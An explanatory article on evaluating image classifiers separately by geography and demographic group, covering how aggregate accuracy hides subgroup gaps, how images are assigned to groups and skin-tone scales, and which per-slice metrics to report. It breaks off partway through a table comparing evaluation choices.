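# Measuring image classifiers separately by geography and demographic group

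## What is a sliced evaluation, and how can a good average hide a bad result?

An image classifier is a program that sorts photographs into a fixed set of categories. Developers test it on photographs whose correct categories they already know, and usually publish one figure, the percentage it gets right across the whole collection. A sliced evaluation divides the collection into parts, such as the photographs from each country or the photographs of older people, and gives the percentage for each part. Researchers call this disaggregated evaluation, which Barocas, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems*, define as assessing and reporting a system's performance separately for different groups of people. The same method works for places, household incomes or any other attribute recorded for the images.

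### Classifiers, test sets and accuracy

A classifier uses an image's pixel values to compute a score for each category on its list. Its answer is the category with the highest score. Developers measure how often that answer is right using a test set of images that were not used to train the classifier and whose labels people have checked.

The best-known test set belongs to the ImageNet challenge, a yearly competition that began in 2010. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how the organisers collected photographs from Flickr and other search engines and had people confirm one of 1,000 labels for each. According to *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (2014), the edition used from 2012 to 2014 had 1.3 million training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images. The organisers kept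 the test labels private.

Top-1 accuracy is the share of test images for which the highest-scoring category matches the label. Top-5 accuracy is the share for which the label is among the five highest-scoring categories. The competition used the more lenient measure because labelling every object in more than a million photographs would have cost too much. A photograph labelled "strawberry" may also contain an apple, and a program cannot determine from the image which of the two the annotator chose. If it ranks apple first and strawberry third, its answer is wrong under top-1 but correct under top-5. Russakovsky and colleagues also tried a measure that penalised confusing two breeds of dog less than confusing a dog with a container ship. All three measures ranked the competing programs in the same order, so from 2012 the competition used only top-5.

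Progress by that measure was fast. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) reports that the winning top-5 error, which is 100% minus the accuracy, fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 2.25% in 2017, compared with roughly 5% for a trained human. The organisers then retired the classification contest. But an error rate of 2.25% on 100,000 images still means 2,250 mistakes, and the rate doesn't show how they are distributed. They could be spread evenly, or they could include every image from a country that contributed 2,000 photographs.

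### The aggregate as a weighted average

A slice is the part of a test set that shares a stated attribute, such as photographs taken in one country. Aggregate accuracy is the share of correct answers over the whole test set, with all slices pooled. Suppose a test set of N images divides into k slices so that every image belongs to exactly one of them. A slice with n images and accuracy A contributes n × A correct answers. Adding up the contributions and dividing by N gives

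aggregate accuracy = (n₁/N) × A₁ + (n₂/N) × A₂ + … + (nₖ/N) × Aₖ

The aggregate accuracy is therefore the average of the slice accuracies, weighted by slice size. This holds for both top-1 and top-5 accuracy, since each is the mean of per-image scores of one or zero.

Take a test set with 9,000 images from region A and 1,000 from region B:

| | Images | Correct answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
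| Region A | 9,000 | 8,280 | 92% |
| Region B | 1,000 | 650 | 65% |
| Whole test set | 10,000 | 8,930 | 89.3% |

The classifier fails on about one photograph in twelve from region A and more than one in three from region B, a gap of 27 percentage points. The aggregate accuracy of 89.3% is close to region A's figure because region A supplies nine images in ten. Weighting the two regions equally gives (92 + 65) / 2 = 78.5%. The 89.3% figure is the chance of a correct answer on an image drawn at random from this test set, while 78.5% is the chance if a coin toss first decides which region the image is drawn from. Neither average shows the gap, since a classifier that scored 78.5% in both regions would have the same equal-weight average.

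The aggregate also changes little when accuracy drops sharply in a small group. If accuracy in region B drops from 65% to 55%, the aggregate falls by only one point, to 88.3%. If the classifier fails on every image from region B, the aggregate is still 82.8%. Because each point gained in region A offsets nine points lost in region B, a new version of the classifier can look like an improvement while getting much worse for some of its users. For example, if accuracy rises from 92% to 94% in region A and falls from 65% to 50% in region B, the aggregate rises from 89.3% to 89.6%. Barocas and colleagues give the limiting case, a system with 90% accuracy that is right on all 90 examples from one group and wrong on all 10 from another.

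A slice's accuracy is also an average, so it can hide a bad result too. Region B's 65% could combine 75% accuracy on 800 city photographs with 25% on 200 rural ones. Evaluators therefore also report intersectional slices, which combine two or more attributes. The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw, whose work gave the idea its name, discussed a failed lawsuit of 1976 in which Emma DeGraffenreid and others accused General Motors of discriminating against Black women in hiring. The judges observed that the company hired many women and many Black people, but missed that the women were all white secretaries and the Black employees were all men on the factory floor. Separate totals by sex and by race could both look reassuring even if the company hired no Black women.

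### Who uses sliced results

Sliced evaluation helps developers find specific faults and act on them. A company that learns its object detector misses stop signs in snow can collect more photographs from snowy places, or hold back the product in regions where it snows. An aggregate score would not have revealed the problem.

The aggregate accuracy depends on the mix of images in the test set as well as on the classifier, and a buyer's mix may be quite different. A buyer can therefore weight the slice accuracies to match its own mix. For a firm that expects 60% of its images to come from region B, the result is 0.4 × 92 + 0.6 × 65 = 75.8%, well below the advertised 89.3%. This assumes that the firm's images from each region resemble those in the test set, which may be optimistic. In *Face Recognition Vendor Test 2002*, Phillips, Grother and colleagues (2003) gave much the same advice to government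 agencies considering face recognition, which compares photographs of faces to decide whether they show the same person. They recommended that an agency estimate a system's performance for the demographic make-up of the people who will use it before putting it into service.

Outside auditors, such as academics, journalists and public bodies, slice results to hold developers to account. Barocas and colleagues point out that most well-known evaluations come from outsiders, perhaps because companies seldom publish their own. Independence makes an audit more credible but limits what the auditor can learn, since an outsider can usually only submit images and see the outputs, whereas the developer knows the components and how they fit together.

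### Testing a suspected gap and searching for an unknown one

An evaluator may suspect, for instance, that a classifier does worse on photographs from region B, and build a test to settle the question. Barocas and colleagues call this a confirmatory evaluation and compare it to a scientific experiment, because the evaluator states the hypothesis beforehand and accounts for everything else that could affect performance, such as lighting or pose. This is feasible only for a few groups and a few other influences. In an exploratory evaluation, the evaluator looks for differences worth investigating and doesn't claim to settle anything. They think most of the famous evaluations are exploratory because confirmatory ones are so hard to carry out.

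Exploring slices to find bad results is difficult because there are so many to check. Ten attributes with three possible values each make 30 slices, and combining the attributes in pairs adds 405 more. Some of these will look bad by chance. Often nobody has recorded the attribute that matters, so there is no ready-made slice to check.

Slice discovery algorithms are designed for this second situation. In *Domino* (2022), the algorithm receives a trained classifier and a labelled dataset and must return groups of images that each correspond to a concept a domain expert would recognise. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) also explicitly requires the average loss, a numerical measure of how wrong the predictions are, to be higher in the slice than in the whole population by a set margin. Typically the algorithm clusters the images by content, taking the classifier's errors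 into account, and a person then describes what the images in each cluster have in common.

In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested whether people's descriptions of a model's weak spots are true. They trained a standard network to recognise everyday objects and ran two algorithms, Domino and PlaneSpot, on its results for five of them, including giraffes, skis and broccoli. For comparison, they drew random samples of the network's mistakes. Fifteen computer science students each looked at 12 slices and, for each slice, described a group of images on which they thought the network did badly, such as broccoli on pizza. The researchers then gathered a separate sample of images matching each description and counted the description as correct if accuracy on those images was at least 20 points below accuracy for that object overall.

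Of the 136 hypotheses for which the researchers found enough matching images, 51% were correct. The rate was 73% with Domino, 49% with PlaneSpot and 35% with the random mistakes, and only the difference between Domino and the random mistakes was statistically significant. Hypotheses were no more likely to be correct when most of the images in a slice fitted the student's description. When at least 15 of the 20 images shown did so, 60% of the hypotheses were correct, compared with 61% for the two algorithms' slices overall.

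A plausible explanation from Johnson and colleagues is that an algorithm that selects for errors can pick out the failures within a group and leave behind the images the network got right. Every picture in the slice may show broccoli on pizza, even though the network classifies most pictures of broccoli on pizza correctly. The remedy, which *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) recommends, is to treat the discovered slice as a hypothesis and test it on a full or fresh set of images of that kind. The study by Johnson and colleagues is small, with one network and student volunteers, but the selection effect it illustrates arises whenever a gap is measured on the same images that revealed it.

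### From vendor tests to model cards

Reporting results by group became established early in face recognition. The United States government had tested these systems since the 1990s, but it split the results only by conditions such as lighting, pose and the time between two photographs. The 2002 test added sex and age. Phillips and colleagues used 121,589 photographs of 37,437 people from the State Department's archive of Mexican visa applications, and found that every system identified men more often than women and that older people were easier to recognise than younger ones. They could not study race in any detail because nearly everyone in the archive was Mexican.

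Two audits by researchers brought sliced evaluation wider attention. Gender Shades (2018) found that commercial gender classifiers were least accurate for darker-skinned women, and a 2019 study of household objects found that object classifiers were less accurate on images from poorer countries and homes. Also in 2019, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, published accuracy figures for face recognition by sex, age, and race or country of birth, for readers including policymakers and managers of such systems. NIST still runs these tests. In *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*, Singal (2026) reported in September that demographic disparities persisted in the latest round.

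Outsiders ran all of these tests on systems already on sale. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that developers publish such figures themselves when they release a model. The figures would go in a model card, a document of one or two pages that describes the model's intended uses, its test data and its results for single and intersectional groups, with their statistical uncertainty. Medicine offered a precedent, since the US Food and Drug Administration has required clinical trial results by age, race and gender since 1998.

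Mitchell and colleagues gave the example of a smile detector tested on photographs of celebrities. When it labelled an older man as smiling, it was wrong much more often than it was for other groups, and it missed a larger share of real smiles among men than among women. They concluded that the classifier might not suit a diverse audience, and that further training on images of older men could help. They also noted in the model card, their standard summary of a classifier's performance and limits, that the dataset had no labels for skin type and that annotators had judged age and gender by appearance. They acknowledged that the weakness of model cards is that their reliability depends on whoever fills them in.

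Model cards spread widely, but reporting results by group spread much less. *Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) examined ten cards, five that earlier studies had praised and five for models then trending on the sharing platform Hugging Face. All ten described the data, the training process or the results, but none explained which factors influence the model's accuracy. The original proposal for model cards has a section for this. The sample is small and contains no image classifier, so it is evidence about documentation habits in general. A broader survey, *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025), found a similar gap when it scored how much detail developers give about their own models. For differences in performance between groups, Ai2, AI21 Labs and Z.ai averaged 0.0 and Anthropic averaged 0.67. For sensitive content, the same four developers averaged between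 0.83 and 1.43.

Outsiders do little to fill the gap. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, compiled public results for 5,816 AI models on 635 benchmarks and found that only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs. They criticise recording an evaluation as only a model, a benchmark and a number, and propose filing each score under the subset of the benchmark that produced it.

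## How do you decide which images belong to which place or group?

An evaluator who wants a separate score for older women, or for kitchens in Kenya, must first decide which images belong to each group. This means finding out where each photo was taken, setting the age at which a person counts as older, and choosing whether to ask the people in the pictures or judge them by appearance. Different choices put different images in a group, which can change the measured accuracy of the same classifier.

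### Goal, groups and data

Barocas and colleagues set out the choices behind every disaggregated evaluation, beginning with its goal, which may be to show that a gap exists or to find out what causes it. If the question concerns particular people who have already used a system, the test data must come from them. If it concerns anyone who might use the system in future, the test set needs plenty of images from every group. It also matters who runs the evaluation, because a company can ask its customers how old they are or where they live, while an outsider often has only the images.

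The next choice is which groups to compare. Race and gender are social categories, and their boundaries differ between countries and change over time. Skin tone and hair length are visible in a photograph, but a finding about short hair doesn't show whether a system fails women. That matters because some of the most disadvantaged groups in society are defined by race and gender. Visible properties also require judgement, since somebody must decide how short hair has to be to count as short.

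Evaluators can get the images in four ways. Reusing an existing dataset is cheap, but it may contain few people from the group of interest. Gender Shades found that darker-skinned women made up 7.4% of one well-known face dataset and 4.4% of another, so it built a new dataset from pictures on parliamentary websites. Taking pictures from the web gives evaluators more control over who is included, but they usually have to guess each person's group. Images from a system's own users reflect the conditions in which it works, though they may also lack group labels. The most flexible and most expensive method is to pay people for photographs and ask them about themselves.

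### Country, region, setting and income

Evaluators often slice by country because a place name or a pair of coordinates is usually enough to identify one. When some countries supply too few images, merging countries into continents produces a score that mostly reflects whichever country supplied the most photographs. A classifier could fail on most photographs from Haiti and still score well on North America if most of the continent's photographs came from the United States.

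Real collections are lopsided in this way. *Where Do Images Come From?* (Basu, Bahl and colleagues, 2026) estimates the origins of images in three large collections that developers use to train image models. In one of them, Re-LAION2B-en, North America accounts for 42.8% of the captions that mention a place, more than any other continent. Within that continent, however, the collection consistently over-represents the United States and often under-represents Haiti, compared with real-world statistics on things such as hotels and roads.

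Comparing cities with villages requires a more precise location than the country, since a slice labelled "Nigeria" might consist mostly of photographs from Lagos. In *Casual Conversations v2*, Hazirbas, Bang and colleagues (2022) planned a dataset of people speaking on video. They considered recording longitude and latitude, but their concern was languages and dialects, and they judged country, state or region, and city to be enough. A city's name may be too coarse for photographs of homes or roads, because it can cover both a dense centre and farmland at the edge.

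Household income is often more closely related to what a photograph shows than country is, since it affects what kind of stove or toilet a home has. Dollar Street, a collection of photographs of household items from 63 countries, records the country, the region and the household's monthly income. Grouping its images by income instead of country puts poor homes in Kenya with poor homes in Peru rather than with rich homes in Kenya. But someone has to ask each household what it earns. An evaluator without that information can use the country's average income, but this assigns the same figure to rich and poor homes in that country.

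### Where location labels come from

The photographer usually knows where the picture was taken, so the best source is the photographer's own record. Evaluators have such records mainly when people take or submit photographs for a dataset, as they did for Dollar Street and GeoDE, another collection of objects from around the world. Even with a correct record, if a Brazilian who lives in Portugal submits a holiday picture from Japan, the evaluator must decide whether the slice is about scenery, residents or nationals.

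Phones and cameras can write GPS coordinates into an image file, and the photo-sharing site Flickr lets users add a location to a picture. Basu and colleagues report that most earlier studies of where datasets come from used Flickr's records or outside services. But they found that images gathered from the wider web often lack reliable locations, and that web addresses are a poor substitute. A British newspaper's website, for example, may carry a photograph of Nairobi.

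Some AI models can guess a picture's location from the image alone. The researchers decided against using them because web-scale collections have no true locations to check the guesses against. The guesses could also skew which pictures end up in each slice of the evaluation. If a model recognises Kenya by its red dirt roads, it will leave out Kenyan photographs that look like they were taken elsewhere, and the slice will contain only photographs with features the model associates with Kenya.

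They used captions instead. For each of 20 common subjects, such as houses, kitchens, cars and flags, they sampled up to a million captions containing the word from each English collection. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, picked out any place names. The program looked these up in GeoNames, a database of places, and gave the closest matches to the model, which chose a country. The context helps with names such as Cambridge, which could be in England or Massachusetts, and Buffalo, which could be an animal.

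The team measured the method's error on three sets of text whose countries were already known. Precision is the share of assigned countries that are correct, and recall is the share of countries in the text that the method finds.

| Test text | Matching words against a list of places: precision / recall | Language model with database: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 real web captions | 90% / 28% | 91% / 93% |
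| About 57,000 captions with place names swapped in from around the world | 24% / 80% | 97% / 91% |
| 1,665 Wikipedia sentences about ten countries with small economies | 13% / 81% | 95% / 91% |

Roughly one in eleven countries assigned from real captions is wrong. The photograph must also show what its caption mentions, since a caption about a house may accompany a portrait of its owner. The researchers trained a second classifier to remove images that fail this test, using labels from paid volunteers. Any two volunteers agreed 83.6% of the time.

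Across the three English collections, the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada supplied 48.0% of the images with a known location. African countries supplied 3.8% and South American countries 1.8%. A country's share was closely correlated with the size of its economy (0.82, where 1 is a perfect correlation). Caption language also made a large difference, with South America's share reaching 26.4% among Spanish captions in the multilingual part of Re-LAION.

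These shares leave out more than half of the images, because between 55% and 58% of the English captions had no usable location. The proportion also varies by subject. In Re-LAION2B-en, about 20% of captions mentioning flags lacked a location, compared with 83% for kitchens and 85% for living rooms. A slice of Kenyan kitchens built this way would contain only the few whose captions included a location. Those kitchens could differ from ordinary ones, because people may be more likely to name the country when they are advertising a holiday home or describing something unusual.

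### Asking people, judging by eye and letting a program guess

Photographs of people also raise the question of who supplies the label. In 2021, Facebook's AI researchers released Casual Conversations, a set of more than 45,000 videos of 3,011 paid adults in five American cities. Hazirbas, Bitton and colleagues (2021) explain in *Towards Measuring Fairness in AI* that participants stated their own age and gender because a person's appearance can differ from how they identify. Participants could choose male, female or other as their gender, or decline to answer, and 0.1% chose "other".

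*The Casual Conversations v2 Dataset* (Porgali, Albiero and colleagues, 2023) describes the broader second version, which has 26,467 videos of 5,567 people in Brazil, India, Indonesia, Mexico, Vietnam, the Philippines and the United States. Participants could choose to report any of seven kinds of information, including age, gender, disability and location. The planned gender options included transgender man, transgender woman, non-binary and a space for people's own words. Hazirbas and colleagues left race out of the 2022 plan because countries define it differently and because skin tone is closer to what an image model receives.

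Self-reports are suited to testing whether a system works for people who identify in a certain way. *Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness* (Schumann, Olanubi and colleagues, 2023) argues that labels based on appearance are better for testing how a model responds to what people look like. Appearance is also the only basis for labeling computer-generated people, who can't report their own identity. Self-reports are expensive, and the people who provide them tend to appear in tidier pictures than those found on the web.

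Strangers judging people by appearance agree more often on some attributes than on others. In *Uncurated Image-Text Datasets*, Garcia, Hirota and colleagues (2023) asked three paid annotators to label each person in thousands of web images. Annotators could always answer "unsure". The table gives the share of people on whom all three agreed, and Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect.

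| Attribute | Categories | All three agreed | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 2 | 92.5% | 0.89 |
| Age | 5 | 48.8% | 0.44 |
| Ethnicity | 8 | 50.9% | 0.41 |
| Skin tone, six types | 6 | 27.1% | 0.24 |
| Skin tone, lighter or darker | 2 | 80.0% | 0.59 |

Agreement doesn't make a label correct, because three strangers can agree on a gender that the person would reject. Nearly three-quarters of the annotators also lived in the United States, which may have made them agree more about ethnicity than a more varied group would. Because strangers can misjudge gender, *MIAP*, a set of labels for people in Google's Open Images collection, uses the words "perceived gender presentation" and has an "unknown" option. According to *A Step Toward More Inclusive People Annotations for Fairness* (2021), which introduced MIAP, evaluators should refer to gender identity only when people can report their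 own.

Leaving out the doubtful cases also changes the slice. For *Understanding and Evaluating Racial Biases in Image Captioning*, Zhao, Wang and Russakovsky (2021) collected labels for 28,315 people in COCO, a widely used collection of everyday photographs. Annotators were unsure of the gender of 26.6% of them. They disagreed most often about children, people with hidden faces and people who didn't fit stereotypes, such as women with short hair. If an evaluator drops these people, the slice of women will contain too many women with long hair, and a classifier that relies on hair length will seem more accurate than it is.

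Instead of using annotators, some researchers assign gender by searching captions for words such as "man" and "woman". Zhao and colleagues checked this method on 5,413 COCO images. Their own labels matched the captions on 66.3% of the images and contradicted them on only 1.4%. They found that the remaining 32.3% couldn't reliably be assigned a single gender, often because the person was too small or the image showed both men and women. *Vision-Language Models Performing Zero-Shot Tasks Exhibit Gender-based Disparities* (2023) acknowledges another limitation, that the words in a caption also reflect how its writer saw the person.

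The cheapest method is to let another program infer the group. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025), a survey of the field, describes this as a common substitute when law or privacy prevents researchers from collecting the real information. Its errors can shrink a gap. Suppose a classifier is right on 90% of images from group A and 70% from group B. If 95% of the images labelled A really show group A, and 80% of those labelled B really show group B, the measured accuracies are

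A: 0.95 × 90 + 0.05 × 70 = 89%

B: 0.80 × 70 + 0.20 × 90 = 74%

The true gap of 20 points appears as 15. In general, if a share p of the images labelled A and a share q of those labelled B have the right label, the measured gap is (p + q − 1) times the true one. This assumes that mislabelled images are as easy to classify as others from the same true group. If they aren't, labelling errors can produce a measured gap where none exists. For instance, a program may put dimly lit faces in the darker-skinned group, and the classifier may fail on dim photographs of anyone.

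*How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) reports that inferred race labels pulled the disparities estimated by statistical models towards the majority group, even when most labels were right. The labels could also produce false signs of unfairness. Images add another problem because a program normally has to find a face before it can label it. Schumann and colleagues warn that if the face detector misses more people in one group, those people get no label and are left out of the evaluation.

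### Skin-tone scales

For many years, researchers who grouped images by skin tone used the Fitzpatrick scale. The dermatologist Thomas Fitzpatrick designed it in the 1970s to predict how skin would react to ultraviolet light during treatment. People with type I skin always burn and never tan, and people with type VI never burn. The original scale had four types, and Fitzpatrick later added V and VI to include people of Asian, Indian and African heritage. Doctors assigned a type from hair, eyes and past sunburn as well as skin. An annotator with only a photograph can't ask about sunburn, and so uses the scale to rank skin roughly by colour.

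The Fitzpatrick scale divides light skin more finely than dark skin. Hazirbas and colleagues count three types for white skin, two for brown and one for black. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) cites evidence that people with darker skin in particular find the scale less inclusive than other scales, and that it misses differences in hue between people whose skin is equally light or dark.

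Evaluators usually merge the six types into fewer groups. The first Casual Conversations study suggests three pairs, with types III and IV together as medium. Garcia and colleagues, like Zhao and colleagues, use two groups, calling I to III lighter and IV to VI darker. *Fairness is in the details* (2025), an audit of face datasets, merged types III and IV because the three non-experts who labelled every image rarely all agreed on them. A person near the boundary between III and IV could therefore be placed in either group of a two-way comparison.

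The Monk scale, which the sociologist Ellis Monk developed with Google, has ten tones and distinguishes more shades of dark skin. Schumann and colleagues tested it on 1,515 photographs of 19 people, using a reference tone that Monk had supplied for each person. Five annotators from each of India, the Philippines, Brazil, Hungary and Ghana rated every image. The median of all 25 answers was within one tone of Monk's for 18 of the 19 people.

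Annotators from different regions nevertheless saw different tones. In a smaller test with professional photographers, those in India tended to place a person between tones 3 and 5, while those in the United States placed the same person between 5 and 7. Zhao and colleagues had found no substantial difference in skin-tone labels between annotators of the same race and annotators of different races, but they did not test for region. Schumann and colleagues recommend at least two annotators from each of five regions, or ten ratings per image instead of the usual three, especially for difficult photographs.

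Ten tones also make exact agreement harder. In *Skin Tone in the Wild*, Matias, Lobo and colleagues (2026) had one expert assign Monk tones to 3,564 people, and two others independently label 1,000 of them. The annotators chose exactly the same tone only 38.8% of the time but were within one tone 88% of the time. The researchers also report a reliability score of 0.94 out of 1, which is so high because it measures whether annotators rank people similarly across the whole scale, and small disagreements hardly affect it. Such labels can separate light skin from dark, but if they were used to form ten groups, each would contain many people whom another annotator would have put in a neighboring group.

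Measuring colour from the pixels might seem more objective. A common formula, the individual typology angle, is

ITA = arctan((L* − 50) / b*) × 180/π

where L* is lightness and b* runs from blue to yellow. Skin with L* = 70 and b* = 15 has an angle of 53 degrees. If a dimmer room lowers L* to 60 and leaves b* unchanged, the angle falls to 34 degrees although the person is the same. The formula also ignores the balance of red and green. It works well with controlled lighting and calibrated cameras, but Matias and colleagues point out that strong light can make a person with the darkest Monk tone look like a 3. They trained a network that looks at the whole image and reached about 90% accuracy within one tone, which makes it useful for estimating the make-up of a large dataset but still leaves many people near the boundary of a slice on the wrong side.

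### Age bands and disability

Evaluators have to decide where to divide age groups. The World Bank uses 0–14, 15–64 and 65 or over, while FairFace, a collection of face images, mostly uses ten-year bands. One dataset that Hazirbas and colleagues reviewed for their 2022 plan puts everyone from 3 to 39 in a group called "young adults". The first Casual Conversations study used 18–30, 31–45 and 46–85. A classifier could fail badly on people over 75 and still score well on the oldest band if it did well on people in their fifties. Recording exact ages, or at least narrow bands, lets later evaluators regroup people to suit their question. Neither version of Casual Conversations includes children, so evaluators can't use either one to test classifiers on them.

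Disability doesn't form an obvious scale. People can have several disabilities, each to a different degree, and these can change over time. The 2022 plan proposes categories for vision, hearing, movement, speech and cognition, and for people who use assistive technology. Its vision category includes both blind people and people who wear glasses, so a classifier could do very well on that category while failing every blind person in it.

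Evaluators must also decide whether to group images by the disability of the person photographed or of the photographer. One group might contain photographs of wheelchair users, to test whether a classifier recognises the people or objects in them. Another might contain photographs taken by blind people, in which the object is often blurred or partly outside the frame. A picture may not reveal the photographer's disability, so the evaluator has to learn about it from a questionnaire or from the service that collected the images.

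The way images are collected can exclude people the slice is supposed to represent. Barocas and colleagues cite research that found many people with disabilities couldn't record and upload the samples that might have improved systems for people like them. A slice that includes only people who managed to upload a picture will probably overstate how well the classifier works for the rest.

### Several people, and several attributes

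A classifier gives one answer for an image, but the image may show a man, two women and a child. Zhao and colleagues label the image by the person who takes up the largest area. If the second-largest person has a different gender and takes up more than half as much area, they label the image "both". A picture with a man covering 40,000 pixels and a woman covering 25,000 therefore counts as both, but it would count as male if the woman covered only 15,000. Garcia and colleagues instead use only images in which everyone has the same label. Each slice then contains only one group, but this excludes mixed families, offices and crowds, so the results apply to a narrower set of pictures. When a system gives a separate answer for each person, as in pedestrian detection, the evaluator can label people individually.

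Groups shrink quickly when they are defined by more than one attribute. Of the 15,762 COCO images that Zhao and colleagues labelled, only 226, or 1.4%, showed darker-skinned women. Each added attribute also brings more labelling errors. In Garcia and colleagues' study, all three annotators agreed on gender for 92.5% of people and on lighter or darker skin for 80.0%. If the disagreements were unrelated, all three would agree on both attributes for about 74% of people.

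Combining attributes can still be necessary to make a fair comparison. In the second Casual Conversations dataset, the median age of participants is 25 in India and 34 in the United States. Age could therefore partly explain a gap in a classifier's performance between the two countries. Comparing people of the same age in each country removes that explanation, if the dataset includes enough of them.

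### Fixing the slices before seeing results

All these choices let an evaluator influence the result, even unintentionally. There are 9 ways to divide the ten Monk tones into two groups of neighbouring tones and 36 ways to divide them into three. An evaluator who tries all 45 can report the one that makes the gap look largest or smallest. Evaluators can do the same with age bands, regions and rules for crowded pictures.

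For a confirmatory evaluation, the evaluator should write down the groups, the source of the labels, the boundaries between groups and how uncertain cases will be treated before running the classifier. Any grouping tried afterwards is exploratory. Publishing the original labels helps others check the grouping. For instance, the first Casual Conversations dataset gives all six skin types so that users can group them as they like.

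### Consent and privacy

Barocas and colleagues point out that the photographer usually chooses a photograph's licence, rather than the people in it, so an image may be free to copy even though nobody in it has agreed to become part of a test. Some laws impose additional limits. Illinois's law on biometric information, which covers measurements of faces and other bodily features, has led to many lawsuits over how companies collect and use data about the state's residents.

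Such rules can change who is in a slice. Sony AI's FHIBE, a set of 10,318 photographs of 1,981 consenting people, excluded residents of California, Illinois, Texas, Washington and mainland China, so any slice of American residents drawn from it lacks people from the two most populous states. According to the *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025), Sony also replaced exact GPS positions with the city and country that participants reported, and published disability information only as totals. This protects participants, but outside users can't compare accuracy for disabled and non-disabled people.

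Collecting the images with consent cost about $308,500, and checks, legal services and the data platform cost another $450,000. That comes to roughly $380 per person, not counting the work of 25 staff. Participants can later withdraw, in which case Sony removes their pictures and asks users to delete the old version. Evaluators who use such a dataset should record which version they used, because a few withdrawals can noticeably change the score of a small slice.

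Some people may not want the slice built at all. Barocas and colleagues note that a dataset recording who belongs to which group can itself be harmful, and that asking disadvantaged people to supply the missing pictures burdens them further.

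## Which numbers should be reported for each slice?

Evaluators usually report the results in a table with one row per slice. At a minimum, each row should give the number of images, the number of distinct people or households they come from, the accuracy, the true and false positive rates where they apply, and an interval showing how much chance could have affected the result. Accuracy alone doesn't show how many images it is based on, or whether the classifier missed objects that were there or reported objects that weren't.

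### Images, people and households

The number of photographs can overstate the amount of evidence, because a classifier tends to get photographs of the same person or home all right or all wrong. If ten photographs show one family's clay stove, a classifier that doesn't recognise the stove will probably fail on all ten, and those failures provide little more evidence than one. The skin-tone test by Schumann and colleagues, for instance, used 1,515 photographs of only 19 people. The confidence interval, usually 95%, should therefore reflect the number of people or households as well as the number of photographs.

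### Two kinds of mistake

Accuracy treats all mistakes alike. Suppose a program decides whether a photograph shows a bicycle, and 100 of the 1,000 photographs in a slice show one. The program finds 80 of these and wrongly reports a bicycle in 90 of the other 900. Its true positive rate (TPR), the share of images with the label that receive it, is 80%. Its false positive rate (FPR), the share of images without the label that receive it, is 10%. Its accuracy is (80 + 810) / 1,000 = 89%, which is lower than the 90% a program would get by never reporting a bicycle.

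These rates apply whenever the answer is yes or no. They also apply to multi-label classifiers, which can give an image several labels, because an evaluator can treat each label as a separate yes-or-no question. For a classifier that picks one of 1,000 categories, a category's true positive rate is the share of its images that the classifier labels correctly. Each category's false positive rate is usually tiny, so top-1 or top-5 accuracy is more informative.

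### Precision and prevalence

Precision is the share of the images given a label that truly have it. It matters to anyone who acts on the results, such as a person searching a photo library for bicycles. But it depends on the prevalence, a, which is the share of images in the slice that truly have the label:

precision = a × TPR / (a × TPR + (1 − a) × FPR)

Suppose the program has a true positive rate of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.1 in each of two slices. Half the images in one slice show a bicycle, compared with a tenth in the other.

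a = 0.5: precision = 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.05) = 89%

a = 0.1: precision = 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.09) = 47%

The 42-point gap in precision comes entirely from how common bicycles are. Accuracy also depends on how common they are, since it equals a × TPR + (1 − a) × (1 − FPR), but here it rises from 85% in the slice with many bicycles to 89% in the slice with few. Reporting only precision would therefore make the program look worse in the second slice, while reporting only accuracy would make it look better.

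Average precision doesn't require anyone to choose a threshold for turning scores into yes or no. The evaluator ranks the images from the highest score to the lowest, computes the precision over all images up to and including each one that truly has the label, and takes the mean. Suppose the ranking of five images is bicycle, no bicycle, bicycle, no bicycle, no bicycle. Precision is 1/1 at the first bicycle and 2/3 at the second, so average precision is 0.83. If the evaluator adds a copy of each image without a bicycle, the second bicycle drops to fourth place, where precision is 2/4, and average precision falls to 0.75 even though the classifier hasn't changed.

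The area under the ROC curve is the chance that a random image with the label scores higher than a random image without it. It is 0.83 for both lists because copying the images without bicycles doesn't change that chance.

### Calibration

A classifier is calibrated if its scores match how often it is right. If it gives each of a set of images an 80% chance of showing a bicycle, 80% of them should show one. Evaluators need to check this within each slice, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out. Suppose 1,000 images receive a score of 80%, and a bicycle appears in 82% of the 900 from region A and 62% of the 100 from region B. The overall figure is exactly 80%, but the scores for region B are 18 points too high. A company that sends only low-scoring images to a human checker would send too few from region B.

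Calibration also depends on prevalence. In the earlier example, a "yes" was right 89% of the time in one slice and 47% in the other, so no single probability attached to "yes" could be correct in both. When prevalence differs, a classifier that makes mistakes at the same rates in two slices will generally be miscalibrated in at least one. The evaluator therefore has to decide whether equal error rates or equal calibration matters more for the intended use.

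### How the choice of method can create or remove a gap

*Towards Reliable Assessments of Demographic Disparities in Multi-Label Image Classifiers* (Hall, Chern et al., 2023) shows how much such decisions can change a result. It identifies seven choices behind any evaluation of this kind and varies several of them in two studies, one of gender and one of geography.

| Choice | Gender study | Geography study |
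|---|---|---|
| Source of images | Visual Genome (108,000 images) and COCO (123,000) | Dollar Street |
| Assigning images to groups | Words such as "man" and "mother" in labels or captions | Continent where the photographer took the picture |
| Matching dataset labels to the model's categories | Not needed, since the model accepts any words | Two different lists of matches |
| Family of metrics | Average precision, and true and false positive rates | Average precision, and top-5 hit rate |
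| Ranking or yes-or-no answers | Both | Ranking |
| Fewest images per label | 50 in each group | No minimum at first, then 30 in each group |
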